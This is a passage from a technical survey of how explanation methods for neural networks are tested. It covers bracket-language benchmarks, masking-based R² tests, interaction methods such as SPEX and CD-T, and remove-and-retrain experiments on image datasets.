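To compare a method's scores with the grammar, Jumelet and Zuidema use the Average Relative Rank (ARR). For each symbol, they rank its interaction scores with all N symbols in the string from 0 for the lowest to N − 1 for the highest. They divide the rank of its true partner by N − 1 and average the results:

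ARR = average over true pairs (i, j) of [rank of j among the scores of i] / (N − 1)

Suppose a method returns these scores for "([])":

| Symbol | With ( | With [ | With ] | With ) | Rank of true partner | Relative rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| [ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3 | 1 |
| ] | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 | 3 | 1 |
| ) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

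In the first row, the true partner ")" ranks second, behind "]", so its relative rank is 2/3. The ARR is (0.67 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.92. Random scores give about 0.5. Like R-precision and AUC, the ARR depends only on the order of the scores.

### Baselines on the bracket task

Jumelet and Zuidema combined each method with several baselines. A fixed baseline replaces missing symbols with zeros, or swaps each bracket for its counterpart of the other type, so that "(" becomes "[" and "]" becomes ")". They also averaged a method's scores over many well-formed strings used as baselines. "Joint sampling" fills the gaps with symbols that occurred together in a training string, and "conditional sampling" draws them only from strings that match the symbols still present.

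They call the occlusion score of a pair "group ablation". The table shows the ARR on Dyck-2, with a dash where they did not test a combination.

| Method | Zeros | Other bracket type | Well-formed strings | Joint sampling | Conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 0.923 | 0.989 |
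| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.952 | 0.991 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | 0.723 | – | – |
| Archipelago | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.250 | – | – |

For the first three methods, the choice of baseline affects the score much more than the choice of method. Changing the baseline can raise the Shapley interaction index from near chance to a perfect score, while the three methods' scores differ by at most 0.001 when the baseline is the other bracket type. The choice of method still matters, because Archipelago did not score much better than chance on this task with any baseline.

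The other bracket type works well as a baseline because matched brackets have to change together for a string to stay well-formed. An ideal network outputs 1 for a well-formed string and 0 for any other. Its output stays at 1 when both outer brackets in "([])" switch type, giving "[[]]", but falls to 0 when the first two brackets switch, giving "[(])". With this baseline, the Shapley interaction index is 4/3 for each matched pair in the string and 1/3 for every other pair.

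Group ablation separates the pairs just as clearly, but it gives the true pairs the lower score. The occlusion score is 1 − 1 = 0 for the outer pair and 1 − 0 = 1 for the first two brackets. Ranking by this score would therefore put the true pairs last, so the ARR of 1.000 suggests that Jumelet and Zuidema reversed the sign before ranking.

The near-perfect ARR also shows that the trained networks responded to nesting and did not only count brackets, which perfect accuracy on the original strings had not established. A network that only counted brackets would treat "[]()" and "[)(]" alike, so group ablation could not identify which ")" in "()()" belongs to the first "(".

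Zeros are different because blank symbols never appeared in training. Perfect accuracy on real strings doesn't determine a network's output for strings with blanks, so the grammar doesn't determine the interaction effects measured from zeros. Attributions with a low ARR in that column may still correctly describe how the network responds to blanks.

Even among baselines made of real strings, the right choice depends on the method. On the identity rule, both Shapley indices were perfect whether the baseline strings were well-formed or corrupted. Group ablation scored 1.00 with well-formed strings and 0.53 with corrupted ones, while Archipelago scored 0.24 with well-formed strings and 1.00 with corrupted ones. Archipelago's build-up score starts from the baseline string. Restoring both opening symbols repairs a corrupted string, which raises the output, but it doesn't change the output for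 a string that was already well-formed.

Group ablation and the two Shapley indices again did best on palindromes, which read the same in both directions. They scored at least 0.999 with well-formed strings as the baseline, compared with 0.921 to 0.980 with the fixed replacement, which was previously the best baseline. With zeros, every method that uses a baseline scored between 0.356 and 0.505.

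Choosing a suitable replacement requires knowledge of the grammar, which someone explaining an unfamiliar network lacks. Jumelet and Zuidema acknowledge that the bracket swap depends heavily on the task. Conditional sampling is more general and did nearly as well, but it requires a good model of which symbols can appear together.

### Contextual decomposition on a planted rule

Jumelet and Zuidema write that they left CD out because its extensions only allow contiguous groups to interact. Matching brackets are often far apart, so these extensions couldn't score them as a pair.

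This is true of ACD, which extends groups by neighbouring words, but not of all the extensions they cite. Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up*, define a CD-based interaction score for any two groups A and B that don't overlap. They call it Decompositional Interdependence (DI):

DI(A, B) = ‖β(A and B) − β(A) − β(B)‖ / ‖β(A and B)‖

Here β is the part of the LSTM's hidden state vector that CD assigns to a group, and the bars denote a vector's norm. DI is therefore the size of CD's surplus relative to the size of its group score, and it has no sign. CD's activation rule can hide a pair's interaction, but the products of gates and content in an LSTM can still give the pair a surplus.

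Saphra and Lopez added a rule modelled on "either ... or" to an LSTM's training data, in which an opening symbol and a phrase of fixed length always came before a closing symbol. The phrases appeared only inside the rule in one training set, but also appeared often outside it in another, so the LSTM could memorise them there.

The LSTM trained on familiar phrases predicted the closing symbol well after those phrases but poorly after new ones, so it evidently relied on the opening symbol and the phrase together. DI between the opening symbol and the phrase was also much higher in this network than in the one trained on unfamiliar phrases. This agreement between score and behaviour is some evidence that CD's surplus can detect a real interaction.

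However, Saphra and Lopez used CD to study how LSTMs learn, not to test CD itself. They did not compare DI with interaction effects from separate runs of the network, and they acknowledge that CD may divide credit wrongly between a group and its interactions. A more direct test would compute CD's surplus for every pair of brackets in the Dyck-2 strings and rank the pairs by ARR. DI alone could be misleading there, because a surplus with the wrong sign would rank as high as a correct one.

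### Hybrid documents and verbs

Tests on real text can also have a known answer, though a less certain one. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, built documents by shuffling sentences from different texts and joining ten at a time. The networks' task was to classify newsgroup posts by topic, or restaurant and shop reviews by whether they were positive. A method scores a hit if the word it ranks highest comes from a text whose label matches the network's prediction.

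In a second test, the network reads the beginning of a sentence and predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. For "the link provided by the editor above", the answer depends on "link", not the closer noun "editor". A method gets a hit if it gives the subject the highest score. The table shows the share of hits for LSTMs. For the verb test, it includes only cases the LSTM predicted correctly.

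| Method | Reviews | Newsgroups | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Occlusion, one word | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Occlusion, three words | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Occlusion, seven words | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Random word | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

Poerner and colleagues score a word by blanking out every run of three or seven words that contains it and averaging the changes in the model's output. This worked better than occluding single words in hybrid documents, probably because several words often point to the same answer and removing one leaves the others in place. It worked worse for verbs, where occluding seven words at a time found the subject less often than always choosing the last word before the verb, which was right 66% of the time. The best group size for occlusion therefore depends on how the evidence is spread through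 the text.

IG's score depended more on the network. On the newsgroup posts, it was 0.60 with the LSTM but 0.89 with a convolutional network. Poerner and colleagues approximated IG's integral with 50 steps and suggest that the LSTM may have needed more. The "decomposition" method they also tested is an earlier technique for LSTMs by Murdoch and Szlam, not CD.

Poerner and colleagues note that their answer keys can be wrong. A positive review may contain negative sentences, and in "few if any events in history" the word "few" is a reasonable clue to a plural verb even though it isn't the subject. They consider the tests more reliable for comparing methods than for measuring absolute accuracy. But a hit depends only on the highest-scoring word, so a method can do well without representing any interaction correctly.

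In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) repeated the verb test on larger models with about 29,000 examples. They found that an earlier benchmark had used the first subject in each sentence as the answer, even when that subject belonged to a different verb. With the correct subjects, the ALTI-Logit method's score on a small GPT-2 model rose from about 0.60 to 0.81.

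The best method also changed with the model. ALTI-Logit, which splits the output into contributions from each layer, ranked one of the subject's words in its top two in 87% of cases on the small GPT-2 but only 69% on a Llama 3 model with a billion parameters. A variant of LRP that also passes shares through the attention weights did so in 71% of cases on GPT-2 and 88% on Llama 3. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference. They did not test CD, and they left out IG partly because a user without a ground truth has no way to choose its baseline.

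### From brackets to English grammar

Jumelet and Zuidema also tested whether results on small formal languages carry over to a large language model. They used RoBERTa, a transformer trained on a large amount of text and fine-tuned to judge whether English sentences are grammatically acceptable. Their answer key was a dependency parse, a tree that links each word to the word it depends on, called its parent. In "I mixed the sugar", the parent of "sugar" is "mixed". The ARR measures how highly a method ranks each word's interaction with its parent.

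| Method | Zeros | Padding symbol | Single-word sampling | Joint sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.702 | 0.757 | 0.518 | 0.491 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.746 | 0.668 | 0.714 | 0.696 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.741 | 0.708 | 0.704 | 0.658 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.577 | 0.516 | – | – |

On the Dyck-2 brackets, joint sampling beat zeros by 0.25 to 0.37 for the first three methods, while on RoBERTa zeros beat joint sampling by 0.05 to 0.21. A tester who chose joint sampling based on the Dyck-2 results would therefore have done worse on RoBERTa than with zeros, at least by this measure.

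Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that zeros are a better neutral value for RoBERTa than for their small networks. This is possible, but their only evidence is the ARR, which is less trustworthy here because RoBERTa's judgements were not perfect and the model may not use the links in the parse. The ARR correlated at only 0.14 with the model's acceptability predictions.

Distance between words complicates the comparison further. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) found that interactions between pairs of words in GPT-2 and BERT steadily weaken as the words get further apart. Since a word's parent is often nearby, a method that just gave neighbouring words high scores could beat chance on RoBERTa. Saphra and Lopez controlled for this by comparing pairs the same number of words apart, and their DI still tended to be higher for words closer together in the parse.

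Jumelet and Zuidema give two possible reasons for the change in order. Results on formal languages may not predict how well a method works on a large model, or they may predict it correctly and RoBERTa may rely on the parse less than expected. They use "Attribution Generalisation problem" to mean the difficulty of carrying evidence of faithfulness from a small, controlled task to a large language model. They also caution that dismissing small tasks altogether would be premature, since some properties of a task may determine whether its results carry over.

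### Equal accuracy by different routes

Even when a network follows a grammar perfectly, its accuracy shows only what it outputs on the strings tested, not how it computes those outputs. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied this on bracket languages, where the obvious procedure is to keep a stack, adding each opening bracket and removing it when its partner arrives. A transformer that did this would attend to the most recent bracket that is still open.

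Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer doesn't need this pattern. A matched pair should have no effect on later predictions, so the contributions of its two brackets only need to cancel. Many attention patterns allow this, including one that gives every position equal weight. The trained transformers they display were all at least 97% accurate, but their attention patterns varied widely and typically did not resemble a stack.

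These differences matter for CD because it is not implementation invariant. They don't matter for occlusion or the Shapley indices, as long as the outputs also agree on every altered input. We can learn from a grammar which brackets belong together, but not how a particular network's internal activations should be divided between them.

A tester can look for the route directly. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's internal activations as features, only a few of which are active at a time. In networks trained on Dyck-2, several features had correlations between 0.81 and 0.93 with simple descriptions, such as one involving brackets at depth 0. Such correlations show that the network contains the information, but not that it uses it.

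Measuring each component's effect on the output provides stronger evidence. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, measured these effects for the 20 components of small transformers trained to reverse or sort number sequences, and compared them with gradient-based scores. The rank correlation between the two was 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting, although the correct rule is fully known in both tasks.

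## Masking tests that leave the model unchanged

Nobody has a grammar or a formula that a large language model follows when it answers questions about a page of text. Testers can still hide parts of the page and record how the output changes. The usual test for large models turns these records into a prediction task:

1. Mask many random subsets of the input and run the model on each.
2. Predict each output from the explanation. For scores with a baseline, the prediction is the output at the baseline plus the scores of all features and interactions that the mask leaves in place.
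3. Compute the share of variance explained, R².

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances between the outputs and their mean)

An R² of 1 means every prediction was exact, 0 means the explanation did no better than always predicting the mean, and a negative value means it did worse. Papers on these methods often call R² "faithfulness", although it measures only how well an explanation predicts the model's outputs for one kind of altered input.

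### The four masks of two features

Two features have four masks. For a logical AND, the outputs on these masks are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so their mean is 0.25 and their squared distances from it add up to 0.75. The best additive prediction, −0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b, is off by 0.25 on each mask. Its squared errors add up to 0.25, so R² is 1 − 0.25/0.75 = 2/3. An explanation with no interaction term therefore explains two thirds of the variance, even though the function's output depends entirely on an interaction.

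For exclusive-or, the outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0. The best additive prediction is 0.5 for every mask, so R² is 0.

The difference comes from how much each interaction effect adds to the variance. Over the four masks, an interaction effect of size I adds I²/16. For the AND, I is 1 and the interaction accounts for a third of the variance (1/16 out of 3/16), while for exclusive-or, I is −2 and it accounts for all of the variance. For the polynomial 2a + b + 3ab, the interaction supplies half of the rise from 0 to 6, but an additive explanation still reaches an R² of 0.89.

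R² can also be low when the scores are right. The table shows the results of predicting from each method's own scores. The exclusive-or column uses the hand-set network with a counting neuron and an AND neuron.

| Explanation | R² on AND | R² on exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| Best additive fit | 0.67 | 0 |
| IG or CD | 0.33 | −1 |
| Build-up, single features only | −0.33 | −3 |
| Build-up with surplus | 1 | 1 |
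| Occlusion with surplus | −1.67 | −7 |

The build-up scores for a and b exactly equal their separate effects from a baseline of zero. Without the surplus, these scores still do worse than the additive fit, even though the additive fit gives each feature of the AND an effect of 0.5 that it doesn't have. A least-squares fit spreads the missing interaction over the single features because this reduces the average error.

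Random masks also rarely resemble the input that the explanation is about. If an input has 1,000 words and each has an even chance of being kept, nearly every mask keeps between 450 and 550 of them. Suppose a model outputs x plus the AND of 20 other features. When every feature equals 1, the output is 2, and half of it comes from the AND. An explanation that includes only x predicts the output correctly unless all 20 features survive the mask, which happens about once in a million masks. On 10,000 random masks, this explanation has a 99% chance of a perfect R².

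### SPEX and ProxySPEX

In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) use this test on a method that searches for interactions among up to 1,000 features. Checking every group is impractical because 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

SPEX (Spectral Explainer) describes the masked outputs as a sum of terms, one for each group of features. Each term is plus or minus a fixed coefficient, and its sign flips whenever the mask adds or removes a member of its group. This is a Fourier transform for on-off inputs. For the AND, the terms for a, b and the pair all have coefficients of size 1/4. The variance is the sum of their squares, 3/16, and the pair contributes the 1/16 from before.

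The method assumes that only a few coefficients are large, and finds them as follows:

1. Choose masks for which the coefficients of many groups add up in each of 256 bins. If few coefficients are large, most of the large ones will be alone in their bin.
2. Repeat the runs with shifted masks. Each shift flips the sign of a coefficient or leaves it alone, depending on which features are in its group.
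3. Read the group's members from the pattern of signs. Small coefficients in the same bin cause errors in the pattern, which SPEX corrects with a code that engineers use for noisy communication channels.
4. Subtract the coefficients found so far and decode the bins again.

SPEX needs about 3 × 2⁸ × 5 × log₂ n model runs for n features, or roughly 38,000 for 1,000 features. The 5 is an approximate limit on the size of the groups it can find. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if the large coefficients are not sparse.

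*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs about tenfold. It fits gradient-boosted trees (as in XGBoost) to the outputs for random masks, then extracts the Fourier coefficients from the trees. This relies on the subgroups of an important large group usually being important too. In samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, removing one feature from an important group left another important group more than 80% of the time.

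Exclusive-or doesn't have this structure. Its pair term is large, but its terms for a and b are 0, so a tree that picks one split at a time gains nothing from splitting on either feature first. ProxySPEX could therefore miss such an interaction even if SPEX finds it.

The two studies used the following models and inputs:

| Data | Features | SPEX tests | ProxySPEX tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Words | DistilBERT, 8 to over 1,000 | DistilBERT, 256–512 |
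| HotpotQA, questions that need several facts | Sentences | Llama-3.2-3B, 8–127 | Llama-3.1-8B, 64–128 |
| DROP, questions that need counting or sorting | Words | Llama-3.2-3B, up to 1,024 | Llama-3-8B, 256–512 |
| MS-COCO, images with captions | Image patches and words | – | CLIP, 60–85 |

For reviews, the output was the model's score for the positive class. For questions, it was a measure of the probability the model assigned to its original answer after masking.

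Kang and colleagues computed R² on 10,000 new random masks per input. On long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that score features one at a time. Methods that check every group up to a certain size were about as good as SPEX on short inputs, but their running time grew rapidly with input length.

In the ProxySPEX tests, the main comparison was with LASSO, which fits an additive explanation and sets small scores to zero. ProxySPEX improved on LASSO's R² by about 15% to 25% on average, measured on 1,000 test masks per input. LASSO's fit levelled off as the number of training masks grew, while ProxySPEX's kept improving. Both methods were fitted to the same masks for the same purpose, so this is good evidence that the models' responses to masking contain interactions that additive scores can't express.

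SPEX was competitive with LASSO only when it had many masks to learn from, so the advantage that Kang and colleagues report depends on a large number of model runs.

Butler and colleagues left SHAP out of the ProxySPEX comparison because its R² was below 0 in earlier tests. Correct Shapley values can have a negative R², like the build-up scores in the first table. Neither study tested CD, so neither provides evidence about its group scores.

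### Insertion and deletion curves for pairs

An insertion curve shows how the model's output rises as the tester adds features to an empty input, most important first. A deletion curve shows how the output falls as the tester removes them in the same order. Both curves need a single ranking of the features, which an explanation with interactions doesn't provide.

Suppose an explanation gives a score of 3 to feature a, 2 to b, 2 to c, and 2 to the interaction of b and c. The best single feature is a, but the best pair is b and c, which total 6, while a and b total 5. No ranking of the features can put a first and also have b and c as its top two.

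Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, therefore look for the best subset of each size separately. Their method, FIxLIP, explains models such as CLIP, which score how well a caption matches an image. For each size k, the test works as follows:

1. Use the explanation to find the k features with the highest predicted output and the k features with the lowest.
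2. Run the model on both subsets.
3. Subtract the second output from the first.

The sum of these differences over all sizes is the area between the two curves. With hundreds of features, a greedy search has to replace an exact one.

On 1,000 image–caption pairs, FIxLIP had a larger area than two methods that score features individually and one, XCLIP, that scores pairs. Baniecki and colleagues attribute XCLIP's poor result to its scoring only pairs of an image patch and a word, which leaves out the effects of individual patches and words and any interactions within the image or the caption.

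XCLIP did very well on their other test, which combines four images into one and checks whether a method links each word to the right image. With all four objects in the caption, XCLIP scored 0.92 and the versions of FIxLIP between 0.81 and 0.86, while methods for single features scored between 0.28 and 0.37. Random scores would give 0.25. This test's answer key assumes that the model matches words and objects as a person would. Still, the two results show that a method can find plausible interactions and fail to predict which subsets raise the output.

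The area between the curves also can't distinguish right from wrong explanations of the AND. Both subsets of size one give an output of 0, and there is only one subset of size two, so every explanation gets an area of 0. The same happens with exclusive-or. The area doesn't depend on the scale of the scores either, because doubling all of them selects the same subsets.

*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) applies a deletion test to groups of pixels. It uses second derivatives to find interacting pixels and merges them into sets of up to a few thousand. Each set's score comes from the absolute slopes of the output along directions given by subsets of its pixels. The score can't be negative, so it can't show that one feature suppresses another.

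The experiments used two measures on two collections of photographs, ImageNet and the bird collection CUB, with four networks each. The Gini index measures how concentrated the scores are on a few pixels. ROAD replaces the top-ranked pixels with noisy estimates based on their neighbours and records how far the network's accuracy falls. H-Sets had the best ROAD score for all eight combinations of collection and network, with 0.26 to 0.38 on ImageNet and 0.60 to 0.65 on CUB. It usually had the highest Gini index too, but concentration isn't evidence of faithfulness, because a method that put its whole score on one random pixel would have a nearly perfect Gini index.

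The ROAD results provide little evidence about interactions, because the test ranks single pixels. On CUB, IG beat all four older group or interaction methods, including Archipelago, on three of the four networks. H-Sets also depends heavily on where it starts each set, which is normally the pixel with the highest IG score in a region. For the ResNet network on CUB, H-Sets scored 0.63 and IG alone scored 0.61, but H-Sets with random starting pixels scored only 0.49. Random starting pixels therefore lowered the score by 0.14, far more than the 0.02 advantage over IG.

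### Contextual decomposition for attention heads

Testers can also mask parts of the model instead of the input. A transformer's attention consists of many units called attention heads. A circuit is a set of components, here attention heads, that is enough to perform a particular task.

Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, extend CD to transformers and use it to find circuits. Their method, CD-T, works as follows:

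1. Split a head's output into its average over a suitable set of texts and the deviation from that average. The deviation is the group's part β, and the average is the remainder γ.
2. Carry both parts forward through the network to the final output, or to heads already in the circuit.
3. Add the heads with the largest effects to the circuit, and remove any head whose absence improves the result.
4. Repeat until the circuit performs about as well as the full model or stops improving.

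An attention head multiplies a "query" from the reading position by a "key" from every other position. The softmax function turns the products into weights that add up to 1, and the head uses these weights to average the "values" at those positions. CD-T calculates the group's part from the group's own queries, keys and values, and assigns all other products to the remainder.

This can give a different number from an intervention. Suppose the group affects the value at one of ten positions, but the query comes entirely from the remainder. The group's part of every query-key product is then 0, and softmax turns the ten zeros into ten weights of 0.1. If the head's real weight on that position is 0.9, the rules as Hsu and colleagues write them assign the group a ninth of what the head passes on.

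They tested CD-T on three tasks for which other researchers had already mapped circuits by hand. In these tasks, the model has to name the recipient of something in a sentence, complete a range of years with a later year, or fill in an argument in a Python function's documentation. CD-T ranked the heads of the hand-mapped circuits above other heads with an average AUC of 97%. It took seconds, while ACDC, which switches off connections one at a time, often took hours without reaching a better AUC. EAP, which uses slopes to approximate such interventions, was about as fast as CD-T but slightly less accurate on two of the three tasks.

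The researchers who mapped these circuits by hand chose which interventions to run and when to stop, so they may have missed a head or included one that matters little. A method that found a missed head would score lower for it. Hsu and colleagues call the circuits an "imperfect reference standard" and say they use them for lack of ground-truth circuits.

They therefore also measured how well a circuit works without the rest of the model's heads:

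faithfulness = (circuit's performance − performance with all heads masked) / (full model's performance − performance with all heads masked)

In the terms used for input features, faithfulness is the circuit's build-up score divided by the build-up score of all the heads. It can exceed 1 because some heads lower performance on the task. Suppose a model's performance is 0 when all heads are masked, and its three heads add 2, 1 and −1. The full model reaches 2, while a circuit with only the first two heads reaches 3, so the circuit's faithfulness is 1.5.

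A circuit containing only the first head has a faithfulness of exactly 1, although it leaves out two heads that affect the output. Performance is also averaged over many texts, so a circuit can match the full model on average but differ on individual texts. Hsu and colleagues say that a circuit with a faithfulness of 1 perfectly replicates the model's behaviour, which is too strong for both reasons.

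CD-T reached a faithfulness of 1 with fewer heads than EAP on all three tasks, but the hand-mapped circuits did better than circuits of the same size from either method. Replacing the masked heads with average activations instead of zeros tended to give CD-T's circuits higher faithfulness on two tasks and made little difference on the third.

Hsu and colleagues also compared CD-T's circuits with random ones. A circuit passed if it was more faithful than at least 80% of the random circuits of a given size. In their abstract, they describe the circuits as "80% more faithful", but the 80% refers to the share of random circuits beaten, not to how much more faithful CD-T's circuits were.

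| Task | Size of CD-T's circuit, share of full model | Largest random circuits it beat, share of full model |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's name | 0.4% | About 60% |
| Later year | 5.5% | About 60% |
| Python documentation | 31.3% | About 80% |

The first circuit is so small partly because each head counts separately at each position in the text. Beating much larger random circuits is good evidence that CD-T selects heads that matter. This result doesn't show that β is the right size, because the test uses β only to choose the heads.

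### Inputs the model never saw

A review with half its words replaced by a marker for unknown words is unlike anything in a sentiment model's training data. Critics of masking tests therefore object that the output reflects how the model handles damaged text and may reveal little about how it reads normal text. In the hand-set colour network, for example, unfamiliar pixel values switched on channels that ordinary images never used.

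One reply is that the model does produce these outputs, so an explanation of its response to masking should predict them. That reply justifies using R² to test claims about masked inputs, but it isn't enough for most readers of an explanation, who want to know about the sentence as written.

Another reply is to use masks that leave more of the input in place. Baniecki and colleagues keep each feature with a probability p that the tester can choose, and suggest values above 0.5 to stay closer to real inputs. But this can make the test more lenient. For the AND, the share of variance that the best additive explanation misses is

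(1 − p) / (1 + p),

which is 54% when p is 0.3, 33% when p is 0.5 and 18% when p is 0.7. The more realistic the masks are, the less an explanation loses by leaving out this interaction.

Mehrotra and colleagues chose ROAD because its estimated pixels are less conspicuous than blank ones. Retraining the model on the altered data also addresses the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but they rejected tests that do this because they require too much computation.

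Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, proposes a stricter definition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). An attribution counts as faithful only if its scores predict the effects of a stated set of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and the model was trained on the altered states these interventions produce or explicitly regularised for them. By this definition, masking an ordinary model with blanks it never saw in training can't establish faithfulness, however high the R² is.

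Their own model, Steerling-8B, meets the second condition for masked words because it was trained to restore texts in which a random share of the words had been masked. This removes the objection that masks are unfamiliar, but only for models trained in this way. However, because the model has learned to guess a missing word from its neighbours, masking a predictable word may change the output little even if the model relies on that word when it is present.

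The first condition depends on which interventions are on the list. Madsen and colleagues use occlusion scores, which measure how much the output changes when a mask replaces a word. For the AND, the occlusion scores of a and b are exactly right if the list contains only single masks. If it also contains masking both together, adding the two scores predicts twice the actual fall for that joint mask. Steerling-8B was trained with masks of many sizes, so a tester could detect this error by including joint masks in the list.

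### Methods that learn from masks

SPEX, ProxySPEX and FIxLIP scores are fitted to predict masked outputs, which is what R² measures. Methods such as IG and CD are designed for a different purpose, so a low R² may only reflect that difference. FIxLIP's performance also depends on how much of the input is masked. Baniecki and colleagues found that p = 0.7 worked better when at least half of the input remained, and p = 0.3 when less than half did.

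The test masks are new, but they come from the same random process as the training masks. A high R² shows that a method can predict the model's response to masks from this process, and a method that had merely memorised its training masks would do badly. The tests can't show that the process was the right one to choose.

The problem is smaller when every method in the comparison learns from the same masks, as ProxySPEX and LASSO do, and harder to avoid when the methods differ in kind. Baniecki and colleagues compare the ranking of predicted outputs instead of their size, because many methods don't try to match the size. This helps, but not when the scores contain no information about the ranking. For example, without the surplus, the build-up scores for the AND predict the same output for all four masks.

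A fairer test of CD would use its group scores directly. For each mask, the tester would compute the CD score of the remaining features as a group and compare it with the group's build-up score from a run of the model. This would measure how far CD departs from the effect of masking without requiring the single-feature scores to add up.

### The TRUST grades

Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, argue that a few successful examples are not enough to establish that an explanation method is trustworthy. They propose a framework called TRUST, which has five tiers and asks for stronger evidence at each one. Yu is a co-author of both CD-T and SPEX, which received the following grades:

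| Tier | What it asks for | CD-T | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An accurate model, and an explanation that is faithful and useful for the task | Partial | Partial |
| 2 | Review by independent experts, in a form that they can manage | Partial | Partial |
| 3 | Stable results that different readers understand in the same way | Partial | Unaddressed |
| 4 | Success on many datasets and in settings with known ground truth | Partial | Partial |
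| 5 | New findings that later experiments confirm | Unaddressed | Unaddressed |

The grades for CD-T concern a model that reads pathology reports and rates the severity of prostate cancer. The model was accurate, and urologists who reviewed the highlighted words found them relevant to the diagnosis. But Sanchez and Yu point out that a circuit of attention heads describes how a computation flows, not a clinical reason, and they see no clear evidence that doctors can translate such a circuit into clinical reasons. This gap lowers the first three grades. CD-T works on different kinds of transformer and on non-medical text, so it gets partial credit on the fourth tier, but it hasn't led to any action that a later experiment could confirm.

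Sanchez and Yu accept SPEX's higher R² on the HotpotQA questions as evidence that it describes the model accurately, but say that researchers find complex interactions between words hard to interpret. HotpotQA's human annotations list relevant passages without saying how they combine, so agreement with them doesn't confirm an interaction. SPEX can be applied to any model, but the SPEX paper tests it on only a handful of datasets and doesn't use its results to improve a model's reasoning.

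Yu co-developed CD-T and SPEX and had no obvious reason to grade them harshly, which makes their low grades more credible. That argument doesn't support the study's best grades, which went to iterative random forests, a method that Yu also co-developed and that inspired the framework. The fourth-tier assessment of iterative random forests cites simulations with known interactions, while those of CD-T and SPEX cite none.

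## Removing features and retraining the model

Retraining helps to answer the objection that masked inputs are unfamiliar to the model. If a new model learns from masked data and still does well on masked test data, the masks left enough information behind. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, built a test on this idea and called it remove-and-retrain (ROAR). It works as follows:

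1. Train a model, and use the attribution method to score every feature of every training and test input.
2. In each input, replace the top-ranked 10% of features with an uninformative value. For images, Hooker and colleagues use the average of each colour channel.
3. Train a new model from random starting weights on the altered training data, and measure its accuracy on the altered test data.
4. Repeat step 3 several times and average the results, because training varies from run to run.
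5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for larger shares, such as 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with features chosen at random.

The better the ranking, the faster accuracy should fall. A ranking that does no better than random removal has failed.

Hooker and colleagues first checked the test on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. For a linear model, they ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last. When they removed features in that order without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, which made the ranking look useful. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left.

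### The original experiment

Hooker and colleagues then ran ROAR on the image collections ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). They trained five networks on each altered dataset. They also ran the reverse test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest. The two tests together required 540 altered datasets and 2,700 trained networks.

Removing pixels at random reduced accuracy surprisingly little when the network was retrained. With 90% of the pixels removed, a retrained network still classified 63.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.7% on intact images. Without retraining, accuracy fell to 0.5%. The table shows accuracy after retraining with 90% of the pixels removed, so lower numbers indicate better attribution methods.

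| Pixels removed first | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact images) | 76.7% | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random | 63.5% | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edges in the image | 65.9% | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Highest IG | 68.2% | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| Highest average of squared IG | 29.4% | 14.9% | 27.8% |
| Highest variance of IG | 25.3% | 16.4% | 25.2% |

IG did worse than random removal on all three collections, at this share and at every smaller one. The last two rows also use IG, but compute it on 15 copies of the image with random noise added. One averages the squared scores, and the other takes the variance of the unsquared scores. Averaging the scores without squaring them, a technique called SmoothGrad, did worse than plain IG, leaving accuracy at 64.5% on Birdsnap and 82.9% on Food 101.

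Part of IG's poor result comes from the signs of its scores. A ranking from highest to lowest puts the most negative pixels last, so they remain when 90% of pixels are removed, yet they may matter as much to the network as the most positive ones. The reverse test on Birdsnap fits this explanation, since networks reached 62.6% accuracy with only IG's top tenth of the pixels and 60.3% with only its bottom tenth, but about 38% with a random tenth. When Hooker and colleagues squared the single IG scores, so that only their size counted, IG did slightly better than random. Ranking interactions by signed surplus would cause the same problem, because it would put strong suppression last.

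### Later runs on CIFAR-10

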